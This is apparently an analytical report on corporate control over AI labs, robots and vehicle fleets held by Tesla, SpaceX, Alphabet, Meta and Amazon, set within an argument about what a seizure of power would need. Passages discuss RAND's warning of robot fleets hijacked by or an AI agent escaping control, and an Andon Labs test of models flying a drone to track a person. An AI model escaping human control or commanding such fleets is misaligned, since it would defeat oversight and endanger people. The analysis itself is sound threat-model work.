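Musk is Tesla's chief executive and a director, and he held about 20 per cent of the company in November 2025, according to SpaceX. Tesla has no equivalent of SpaceX's Class B shares, so other investors hold most of the votes. According to Fortune (2026), Musk has proposed a second class of Tesla shares that would give him at least 25 per cent of the votes, and threatened to build his AI and robotics products elsewhere if he could not get that share.

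The threat suggests that Musk did not think a fifth of the votes was secure. It also shows that he has influence beyond his votes. Many Tesla investors bought their shares because of his plans for AI and robots, and they would lose money if he took those plans to another company.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, reported that the chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board. Mercer Capital, a valuation firm, describes Tesla as "functionally controlled" by Musk and compares a merger with SpaceX to Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company in which Musk was the largest shareholder. Musk, who wanted the SolarCity deal, held a little over a fifth of Tesla's shares, and Tesla's board and most of its other shareholders approved the purchase. Some shareholders sued, and the case ended in Musk's favour only in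 2023.

Tesla also became a shareholder in Musk's AI business. In January 2026 it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, and SpaceX's takeover of xAI a few weeks later turned the investment into SpaceX stock. SpaceX lists Tesla as the owner of about 19 million Class A shares as of May 1, worth about $2.6 billion at the offering price. Tesla can profit if Grok does well, but its shares give it practically no say over xAI because they make up less than 1 per cent of the Class A stock and carry about 0.03 per cent of the votes.

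Most of the trade between the companies consists of sales by Tesla to xAI and SpaceX. The figures below come from SpaceX's prospectus.

| Transaction | 2024 | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's purchases from Tesla | $191 million | $506 million | $303 million |
| SpaceX's purchases from Tesla | $4 million | $147 million | $4 million |
| xAI's revenue from Tesla | None listed | $2 million | $1 million |
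| Tesla's advertising on X | $0.5 million | $4 million | $0.1 million |

Megapacks, the container-sized batteries Tesla makes for power grids and large sites, accounted for $269 million of the $303 million in early 2026. These sums are small for Tesla, which had revenue of about $28 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Condon, *Tesla's Q3 profit drops as it prepares for possible merger*, Associated Press, 2026).

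The payments are also evidence that the companies still operate separately to some extent. SpaceX buys batteries from Tesla, and says the terms of its agreements with Tesla are no less favourable to it than an unrelated company could generally get. Its prospectus also set out a new policy under which the board's audit committee would review transactions in which directors, executives or large shareholders have an interest. Committee members with a stake in the outcome would not take part. Many dealings between the two companies would fall under this policy because of Musk's position at Tesla.

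Two joint projects would tie the companies more closely. SpaceX describes Macrohard as a platform in development that would imitate digital work, help people operate computers and create a software company run entirely by AI. Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project, aims in the long term to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. That is roughly 700 times SpaceX's total computing capacity in mid-2026, which SiliconANGLE put at 1.4 gigawatts. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* called Terafab a multibillion-dollar joint project of Tesla and SpaceX.

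Neither project had binding terms in May 2026. Musk could tell engineers at both companies to start work, but without binding terms Tesla would have no obligation to pay for a chip factory, and the factory's ownership would be unsettled. Tesla's directors would have to consider payment and ownership on behalf of shareholders who may own no SpaceX stock.

Musk can make everyday decisions at both companies, telling Tesla's engineers what to build and xAI's engineers what to train. But an order that plainly sacrificed Tesla's interests for SpaceX's would need the cooperation of Tesla's board and would probably have to be defended in court.

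### The merger talks

A full merger would remove that boundary, and investors were discussing one before SpaceX's shares started trading. On June 4, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had added a warning to its revised prospectus that it might issue a large amount of stock for future transactions. Several Wall Street observers took this as a sign that SpaceX might buy Tesla.

On an October 20 conference call with SpaceX investors, Musk confirmed that both companies had set up special committees to discuss a combination but cautioned that many hurdles remained, Condon reported. A special committee is a small group of directors who consider a deal for the company when other directors or a major shareholder have a conflict of interest. Musk has an obvious conflict because he is chief executive of both the buyer and the seller.

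EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026) noted in November that, according to the companies' quarterly reports, Tesla's committee was reviewing closer ties that might include a merger, while SpaceX's was assessing a combination and had made no decision. Neither company described a structure for the deal. SpaceX listed "whether and when any discussions will continue" among its uncertainties, although companies word such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

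At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, Robyn Denholm, who chairs both Tesla's board and its special committee, told shareholders that Tesla and SpaceX were making progress in merger talks but had no agreement and could not guarantee one. 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并谈判仍在推进，董事长称尚未达成协议* (2026), which draws on Reuters, also reports that the merger was not on the agenda and that Denholm ruled out questions about it. Several Wall Street analysts nonetheless told Reuters that they expected the deal to happen eventually.

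Any deal needs the approval of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). This is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 3.95 billion shares on October 15, so a deal would need the support of about 1.98 billion. If Musk's fifth counts towards the total, he needs another 30 per cent of all shares, or three eighths of those he does not own. If the owners of a quarter of those other shares did not vote, he would need half of the rest. Tesla's committee could also insist on a separate majority of shareholders other than Musk, a common safeguard in such deals.

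Musk has said he is staying out of the discussions, but 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX says a deal would still need his approval. His Class B shares would also let him veto any merger that needs separate Class B approval. He therefore still has some influence over the terms, because both committees know he can reject the result.

### What a merger would change

If SpaceX bought all of Tesla, Tesla would become a subsidiary with no outside shareholders of its own. Sending Tesla's batteries or factory robots to an xAI data centre would then be an internal transfer. Tesla's engineers could still object, but no separate group of shareholders could sue on the grounds that it had harmed Tesla.

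If SpaceX and Tesla merged, Musk's voting power over Tesla's business would depend on which class of shares the combined company issued. If SpaceX paid for Tesla by doubling its number of shares, and all the new shares were Class A, the existing Class B shares would still carry about 71 per cent of the votes. Musk's share of the votes over Tesla's business would rise from a fifth to a clear majority, and the new shares he received for his Tesla stock would add a little more.

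If a merger instead gave every share one vote, and the two companies were worth about the same, Musk would hold roughly a third of the votes in the combined company, counting his restricted SpaceX shares. This would put Tesla and SpaceX under one board but weaken his personal control of SpaceX. He could probably prevent this, because SpaceX's charter requires Class B approval for any change that affects the rights of that class.

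Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, expects a merger to dilute every shareholder except Musk, so each of the others would own a smaller percentage of the combined company than of their present one. That gives some of them a financial reason to vote no. Lambert reported that some of Musk's Tesla stock awards would pay out quickly on a merger, which gives him an incentive to support it.

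Tesla could also lose assets in a SpaceX deal. Tiarsmith's *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"* (2026) lists a possible China sale among the obstacles. If that means selling Tesla's Chinese business, Musk would have firmer control over a smaller company.

A merger would leave many outside parties' rights and powers unchanged. Regulators could still ground a rocket or recall a car, lenders could still enforce their loans, and most Tesla cars would still belong to their drivers.

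### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet owns Google and Google DeepMind outright. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also runs Google and can have the lab put a model into Search, YouTube or Android without negotiating with another company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so they need to agree to exercise final authority, whereas one person holds it at SpaceX. Alphabet still meets the authority test, which allows for a few people.

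Waymo is a little further from the centre, because its outside investors invested to profit from taxis. If Alphabet made Waymo provide cheap services to Google, those investors could object that it was taking value from them. But they could not normally outvote Alphabet, and Waymo is not publicly traded, so Alphabet has fewer people to satisfy than Musk has at Tesla. Waymo is closer to X than to Tesla on the authority test.

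Alphabet's links to SpaceX and Anthropic are much weaker. Google has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2015. SpaceX names it as a party to an investors' agreement that gives certain early shareholders the right to have SpaceX register their shares for sale to the public. That right helps Google sell its shares but does not allow it to direct Starlink. Google is not on SpaceX's June list of shareholders above 5 per cent, and even 5 per cent of all SpaceX shares would carry only about 1 per cent of the votes if they were all Class A.

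SpaceX lists Donald Harrison, a longtime Google executive, as one of its directors. A director can question a plan and learn about it early, but the Class B holders choose a majority of the board, which could outvote him on anything that mattered to Musk.

Alphabet has more money at stake in Anthropic but even less voting power. According to court documents made public in 2025, Google held about 14 per cent of the company, with no votes and no board seat. Anthropic has raised much more money since, so the percentage has probably changed. Google's influence over Anthropic comes from money and computing capacity, which it can decline to supply in future.

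Meta has the simplest arrangement of the large groups. Its AI lab, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp are all parts of one company, and Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive and chairman and controls most of its votes. Meta can therefore put its AI model into WhatsApp without an agreement with another company. Zuckerberg has the kind of authority over Meta's platforms that Musk has over X, and he did not need a merger with a separate AI company to get it. Meta's smart glasses are an exception, because Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica and needs that company's cooperation to raise or cut production.

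Meta and the merged part of the Musk companies have the strongest authority over their assets, with Alphabet close behind. This ranking does not measure how useful the assets are. Meta has complete authority but controls very few machines outside its data centres, while Musk has less certain authority over Tesla's car factories and robot programme.

### Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX

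Anthropic rents enough computing capacity from SpaceX to test the idea that a contract gives no authority. At $1.25 billion a month for three years, the payments would total $45 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* dates the agreement to May 2026 and reports that SpaceX signed another with Google in June. According to SiliconANGLE, cloud agreements from that quarter accounted for $1.6 billion of SpaceX's $2.56 billion in AI revenue.

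SpaceX has an advantage over Anthropic because the chips are in its buildings. It could stop the service first and argue about the contract afterwards. Anthropic would then have to find replacement capacity while every large lab wants more, and its customers might notice slower service within hours. SpaceX also trains a competing model and could use the chips itself, so it can be less careful than a provider with no other use for them.

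Anthropic's advantage is that it is a very large customer. Three months at the full rate would bring SpaceX $3.75 billion, about a quarter of the $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue that EconoTimes' *SpaceX Swings to $4.4 Billion Profit as Tesla Merger Review Continues* (2026) reported. SpaceX has spent heavily on data centres and would quickly need another tenant if Anthropic left, or would have to use the capacity for Grok, which brings in much less money. Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, which both own shares in it and want it to succeed.

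How much leverage each side has depends on how easily the other can leave. SpaceX's reported sales figures suggest that customers may be able to leave early. SiliconANGLE put contracted sales from all the second-quarter cloud agreements at $14.1 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic alone would pay over three years. Such totals generally exclude sales that a customer can cancel without a serious penalty, so a right to leave early would explain much of the difference.

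If either side could leave at three months' notice, Anthropic could switch to cheaper chips and avoid paying most of the $45 billion, and SpaceX could take the capacity back if it needed more for Grok. Three months is a short time to replace a large data centre, though perhaps enough to move some of the work to an existing one. If only Anthropic could leave early, SpaceX would carry more of the risk.

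Neither company can use this leverage to run the other. SpaceX might demand a higher price when the contract ends, but it cannot tell Anthropic which model to train or have Claude steer a satellite. Anthropic can decide what its rented chips compute, within the contract's terms, but has no say over Starlink or X. The contract affects Anthropic's independence more than it affects either company's authority over the other, because Anthropic depends on a competitor's willingness to keep supplying part of its computing.

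Google is tied to SpaceX by both ownership and contract, since it holds SpaceX shares and in June agreed to rent computing capacity from the company. The two also compete in AI. Google benefits financially if SpaceX succeeds, and SpaceX has a reason to keep Google satisfied as a customer. Google would still need SpaceX's agreement, and would probably have to pay, to send data over Starlink or have SpaceX launch a satellite.

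## Humanoid and industrial robots

Musk can tell Tesla's engineers to build robots and xAI's engineers to train models for them, but that authority matters little until there are many robots that can do useful work. No group yet has robots that are both numerous and versatile. Amazon has by far the largest fleet, but nearly all of it moves goods around Amazon's own warehouses. Tesla is building a more versatile robot, but only in small numbers, and its hands still wear out. Alphabet puts its robot models into other companies' machines, and Meta is mostly doing research.

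The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, more than two million of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place. A humanoid robot has arms, hands and usually legs. AI labs care about humanoids because these robots can, in principle, use the same tools, doors and stairs as people.

### From camera images to movements

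Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini Robotics describes a fairly typical robot foundation model. It works in a loop:

1. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
2. A large neural network, which has already learned from text and images on the internet, relates these lists to each other. This is how "the blue cup" comes to match one part of the picture.
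3. A smaller network turns the result into a short series of target positions for the robot's joints.
4. Motors drive the joints towards those targets, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

Engineers write the model as a function, π(images, joint positions, instruction) = next few movements. They train it mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts π until its movements match the person's as closely as possible.

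In the March 2025 version, the large network ran in a data centre and the small one ran on the robot. A full pass took about a quarter of a second but produced several movements, so the robot still received about 50 commands a second. A robot with this design depends on its network connection, and whoever runs the data centre can stop it. A few months later, Google DeepMind released a smaller version that runs entirely on the robot.

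A lab's general models help with planning more than with dexterity because of their training data. The internet has many descriptions of how to make coffee or sort rubbish, so a model trained on it can learn the order of the steps and what the objects look like. But there is almost no record online of how hard to squeeze a wet glass or how a screw feels when it starts to cross its thread. Google DeepMind's later releases reflect this difference by using one model to reason about the task and break it into steps, and another to carry out each step.

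Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thinks the main remaining challenge is matching AI models' inputs and outputs to real robots (杨, 2026, *马斯克：明年末有望实现Optimus对外交付；王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头*). Part of the difficulty is also mechanical, because robots have hardware problems that AI models can't fix, such as broken fingers.

A lead in general AI would improve a robot's planning quickly but its hand control more slowly. To improve hand control, a lab needs recordings from real robots, which a corporate group that already owns thousands of them can collect without another company's permission. In Teece's terms, the robots and the model are cospecialised, meaning that each depends on the other.

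### How many Optimus robots Tesla has built

Tesla does not publish a count of its Optimus robots. Its report for the third quarter of 2026 gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and left the capacity entry blank, as 易 (2026) pointed out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Musk still gave no count in December, according to *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026).

The best available figures come from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August (relayed by Lambert, 2026, in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). As a rough guess, Tesla built about 5,000 robots from August through November, assuming that "several hundred" means 300 and that the rate held.

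Very few of Tesla's robots do productive work. Lambert reported that Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection, and that those in its factories perform specific programmed tasks in tightly controlled areas under human supervision. None of the robots does general work without a human operator.

*特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla described the robots from its high-volume line in Fremont, California, as the first of mass-production quality, and said its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. But The Information reported that Tesla plans to sell a different version from the current one, which must first pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

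On a call with investors in October, Musk said the unsolved problems with Optimus included its AI, its electromechanical design and keeping the robot from wearing out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main hardware difficulty. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things and tough enough for constant use, and unlike skin, they cannot heal.

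Tesla also lacks training data. Its cars record millions of miles of driving, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. According to 易, Tesla has had robots observe factory workers, paid people to demonstrate tasks and used internet videos. The company now plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in an "Optimus Academy". At 300 robots a week, the first 10,000 would take about eight months to build.

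The link with Musk's AI lab is at an early stage. In early December Musk presented Groktimus, a system that combines xAI's Grok with Tesla's vision and robot technology, according to *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026). It played a video game by operating a computer in real time. The demonstration shows that the two companies' engineers are working together, but a video game doesn't test whether the system can handle fragile objects or cope with worn gears.

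### Tesla's targets and results

Tesla has repeatedly missed its targets for Optimus. Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Tesla All-Hands summary* reports a goal of 5,000 robots within the year. techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* dates that goal to 2025 and says Musk is unlikely to have met it.

In October 2025 Tesla planned to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later it had installed most of the line, but Musk said the line would need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Managers were aiming for just over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026.

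Musk now expects a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Tesla also plans a second line in Texas for ten million robots a year (StatementDog, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The equipment has arrived roughly on schedule, but the finished robots have not, so a factory's planned capacity is a poor guide to how many robots a group will have.

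The supply of parts may limit how many Optimus robots Tesla can build, even if the design works. Some of the robot's joints need a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. According to *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (克雷西, 2026), a million robots would need 14 million reducers, about six times current world output. If Tesla bought all of that output, it could build about 170,000 robots a year.

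### Alphabet's models in other companies' robots

Alphabet has strong AI models for robots but few robots of its own to run them on. Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics announced in January 2026 that they would put Gemini Robotics models into Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and sold it in 2017. The South Korean carmaker Hyundai now controls it and plans a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

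Alphabet once owned Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, but now has only a contract with it. Alphabet can improve Atlas's software, but Hyundai decides how many robots to build, where they work and whether they keep using Google's model. Google has similar partnerships with other robot makers, including Apptronik, in which it owns a minority stake. These partnerships give Google DeepMind data from several kinds of robot, which may help it train better models than a lab with data from only one kind. They don't give Alphabet authority over the robots.

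By 2025, Gemini Robotics could learn seven of eight short tasks from at most 100 demonstrations each, succeeding more than 70 per cent of the time in Google DeepMind's own tests. That is impressive for so few examples, but a robot with a 70 per cent success rate would still fail 300 times in 1,000 daily attempts, and someone would have to deal with those failures.

### Amazon's warehouses and Meta's research

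Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. Most of these robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. One common model, Hercules, can lift more than half a tonne. Amazon also has robot arms, including Vulcan, which has a sense of touch and can handle about three quarters of the types of item Amazon stores.

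These robots work every day without a human operator, which no group can yet claim for its humanoids. They can do this because Amazon designed the buildings around them, with flat floors, standard shelves and areas that people do not enter, and the wheeled robots would be useless on an ordinary street.

In 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates routes across its fleet of warehouse robots and, by Amazon's estimate, cuts their travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon trained DeepFleet on records of robot traffic. The model is separate from the general models Amazon sells to customers, so a breakthrough in those would not automatically improve the warehouses.

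Meta set up a humanoid robotics team in early 2025. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has described a plan to license software to many robot makers, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers. Meta has also published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects successfully 65 to 80 per cent of the time. If the licensing plan works, Meta's models could run on many robots that others own.

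### Chinese makers

Companies outside the four groups build most of the world's humanoids. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Chinese makers supplied more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

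AgiBot, the largest, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000 (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). AgiBot's total is about 370 a week, close to the rate The Information gave for Tesla in August. But AgiBot was delivering to customers, while Tesla kept its robots. Shipment counts may therefore omit much of Tesla's output and overstate the Chinese share of all humanoids built.

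Estimates of humanoid robot shipments also disagree. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a figure between the two, nearly 25,000, from the research firm IDC. Some of the difference may come from whether a robot with arms and a wheeled base counts as a humanoid.

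Few of the Chinese robots do factory work either. Entertainment, education, research and data collection took more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth since then has come from shops, theme parks and other public places, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

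For the bottleneck argument, this means that owning a robot maker does not give a group exclusive access to robots. Another lab could already buy humanoids from Unitree, and so could a government that wanted to match a company's fleet.

### How long a million robots would take

Going from 1,000 robots to a million takes about ten doublings. The table applies the same formula to more recent figures and adds a six-month doubling time.

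| Starting number | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (round example) | 10.0 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 5,000 (rough guess for Optimus) | 7.6 | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 20,000 (AgiBot's total by September 2026) | 5.6 | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 38,000 (all makers' shipments, January to September 2026) | 4.7 | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |

The AgiBot figure is the company's own, as reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The last row is the best starting point because it comes from an outside count, but no single group owns all the robots counted.

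Doubling every six months is close to the current pace. Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, which is almost two doublings in twelve months. It forecasts growth of 210 per cent for the whole year, to more than 50,000 robots, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). That is a doubling about every seven months. Growth from a small base is easier, though. A workshop that makes ten robots a week can double its output by hiring a second shift, but a country that already makes all the world's reducers has to build new reducer factories.

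Tesla plans to increase output from 300 robots a week to 20,000, which would take about six doublings. Reaching full speed in a year would mean doubling output every two months. Output grew faster than that between the second quarter and August, when it rose about tenfold, but it started from a few dozen robots a week.

The table also assumes that no robot ever wears out. Once production levels off, the number of working robots is roughly the rate of production multiplied by how long each robot lasts. A factory that makes a million robots a year eventually keeps about 83,000 working if each lasts a month, or five million if each lasts five years. Durability therefore matters as much as factory capacity, and Musk has named it as one of Tesla's unsolved problems.

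### What a robot costs per hour

Cost affects how fast anyone would want to build robots. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated that a humanoid now costs about $18 an hour to use and might cost less than $1 an hour once companies make them at scale. This cost is the robot's price divided by the hours it works before wearing out, plus hourly repair and electricity costs.

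Such figures depend on assumptions about a robot's price and working life. A $100,000 robot that works for 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of ordinary shifts, costs about $18 an hour before repairs and electricity. A $15,000 robot that works for 20,000 hours costs 75 cents an hour on the same basis, but 20,000 hours is more than two years of nonstop work, and only very large production runs could support a $15,000 price. Electricity adds perhaps 5 to 10 cents an hour for a machine that draws half a kilowatt.

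Both estimates hold only if the robot can do the job about as fast as a person. If it works at half the speed, the cost of the same work doubles. The estimates also depend heavily on how long the robot lasts. A $30,000 robot that fails after a month of continuous running costs about $42 an hour, more than the $30 hourly wage in Binder's example. If Todd's lower figure proved right, companies worldwide would buy robots to save money. A group that wanted a large fleet could then build one openly, with customers paying for the factories.

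### A software update away

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the American research organisation RAND, warns that once robots are common, millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary with advanced AI. The researchers worry most about robots that move around freely, have skilful hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run a general AI model. Few robots have all three features today. The millions in RAND's projections are mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, most of which have no hands.

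The RAND paper is mainly about hijacking, in which someone takes over machines that belong to others. It also considers an AI agent that escapes human control while operating a robot, but a footnote excludes hostile countries that build and deploy their own AI-driven robots for war. The paper comes closest to discussing misuse by a manufacturer when it warns that China might be able to use robots for spying and sabotage if Chinese firms became major suppliers to the United States. Only some of Vermeer and colleagues' proposals would help against a domestic company that misuses its own robots.

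Security measures against intruders do little to restrain a robot's maker. RAND suggests, for example, that robots should accept new software only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. This would stop outsiders from reaching a robot wirelessly, but the robot would still install its maker's updates at the next charge because those are authorised. The rule would at least spread an update over hours or days, giving people some time to notice.

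RAND recommends giving each robot only the speed, strength, sensors and computing power its job requires, on the grounds that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. These limits on what a robot can physically do apply no matter who sends its instructions. RAND also proposes a secure channel through which authorised people could stop or redirect a robot. The channel would restrain a robot's maker only if someone outside the company had access to it.

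A robot maker can misuse its fleet more easily than a hijacker can, because it knows the hardware and doesn't need to find a flaw in the software. If a hijacker took control, the maker would probably notice and send a correction, but nobody is in a position to do the same when the maker misuses the robots. The main checks on the maker are its own engineers, who write and approve each update, and customers, who can unplug the robots. Optimus largely lacks the customer check for now, because Tesla keeps nearly all the robots itself.

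### General models and hardware their lab does not own

AI labs that don't make robots can also learn to run them. Anthropic, for example, worked with the testing company Andon Labs to find out whether general AI models could fly an ordinary indoor drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Search and rescue teams need this skill, but it can also be abused.

Andon Labs split the job into five parts and built a simulated version of each, so that it could test models many times without a real flight. The models had to:

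- build a map of the office from video
- work out the drone's position on the map
- fly from room to room
- recognise the person
- keep the person in view.

Andon's engineers wrote their own solution with the help of AI coding tools, and a model passed a part if it did at least as well. The best of 15 models from three developers was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which passed four parts in at least one of ten attempts. On average over its attempts, it reached the standard on only three.

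On the mapping task, the best models reached about 47 per cent of the engineers' score, and the full flight with a real drone went badly as a result. Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the engineers' program did, but it could not get from one room to another and once flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone moved slowly and the test used only one floor plan, so performance outdoors or in a crowd could be much worse.

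In this test, the models mostly did engineering work, writing and checking programs for the drone while its own electronics kept it level. That work suits a general model, and flying a drone doesn't require dexterity. The result is therefore little evidence about tasks like folding laundry, but it does suggest that a lab can get useful control of simple, mass-produced machines without owning the company that makes them. Newer models did steadily better, and about six months after the best model managed something once, models could do it consistently.

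A cross-holding loses some of its advantage if any good model can run any common machine. The remaining advantage depends on how many machines a company has and whether it has the right to keep using them. Anthropic could buy a thousand drones, for example, but Amazon already has a million robots and the buildings they work in.

### The five tests applied to robots

| Robots | Scale | Command | Authority | Independence | Fitness |
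|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Optimus | Fails, with perhaps a few thousand | Partial: Tesla controls the software, but Grok's role is unproven | Partial: Tesla has its own board | Fails | Fails today |
| Alphabet's robot models | Fails, with few robots of its own | Partial: the models run on partners' robots | Fails for partners' robots | Fails | Fails today |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Passes | Partial: one system directs them, separate from Amazon's general models | Passes | Fails | Fails outside warehouses |
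| Meta's research robots | Fails | Partial, in laboratories | Passes for the few it owns | Fails | Fails |

Every row fails on independence, partly because of materials. The strong, compact motors in a humanoid's joints usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine tenths of the world's supply. When China began to require export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Musk told investors that this was affecting Optimus and that the Chinese government wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use. A foreign government was thus able to slow the programme when Tesla still had very few of the robots.

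Tesla is trying to reduce such dependence. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes investments to secure materials and components in each region as trade becomes less certain. In a call transcript that AllMind published, Musk said that "With Optimus, there is no supply chain" because almost every part is new. Tesla has to make many of the roughly 10,000 parts itself or find firms willing to start making them. This slows production now but could make the company less dependent on outside suppliers later. Tesla would still need to source magnets and metals for motors and gears made in Texas.

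If supplies were cut, existing robots would keep working, but production of new ones would stop and spare parts would eventually run out. Losing maintenance staff would cause problems sooner, because people replace worn fingers, free stuck joints and restart machines that have fallen over. No maker has shown humanoids repairing each other at scale. Amazon's fleet of a million robots is older and sturdier, but it also needs thousands of technicians, as well as workers to pick and pack most of the goods the robots bring. If those workers walked out, the robots could still carry shelves to workstations, but most of the goods would not be packed.

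For the bottleneck argument, the most important test of fitness is whether robots could replace people whose cooperation a seizure of power would need, such as guards, drivers and maintenance crews. Optimus performs set tasks under supervision and Amazon's robots carry shelves, so neither replaces many such people now. A humanoid that could do open-ended work for months without repair could replace more. Tesla's fleet might reach that point suddenly, because Tesla could send new software to robots it had already built. But better software would not make the hands more durable, so Tesla would first have to build robots that last long enough to use it.

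## Self-driving vehicles

Durability still holds back Optimus, but ordinary cars last a decade or more with routine servicing. People buy cars for their own use, so a carmaker doesn't have to pay for the fleet itself. Tesla had delivered 10.2 million vehicles by the end of September 2026, about ten times the number of robots in Amazon's warehouses, and Tesla can send software to most of these vehicles. Cars are therefore the most widespread moving machines that any of the groups can reach remotely, though most still need a person at the wheel.

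### Updates, supervision and robotaxis

Claims about self-driving fleets often mix up cars that only receive over-the-air updates, cars that drive themselves while a person watches, and robotaxis with no driver.

Tesla does not publish a count of its connected cars. The 10.2 million figure in Lambert (2026), *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, comes from the company's third-quarter letter and covers every car Tesla has delivered, including those since scrapped. Tesla built its five-millionth car only in September 2023, so most of the 10.2 million are probably still on the road.

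Tesla's driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, can steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that FSD "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla counts 1.74 million active subscriptions, about one for every six cars it has delivered. Lambert points out that this total includes owners who made a one-time payment, some of them years ago.

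*Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with an older onboard computer. Tesla has given those cars a cut-down version of its newer driving software, so an update that removed the need for a driver might not work on all of them.

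| Type of vehicle | Who or what drives | Approximate number | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that receives updates | A person | Up to 10.2 million Teslas | The customer |
| Car with supervised self-driving | Software, with a person watching | 1.74 million Teslas | The customer |
| Robotaxi | Software, with remote staff on call | 4,000 Waymos, up to 1,300 Teslas, far fewer from Zoox | The operating company |

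### Robotaxis in service

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which draws on a Semafor report. Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Waymo set about adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

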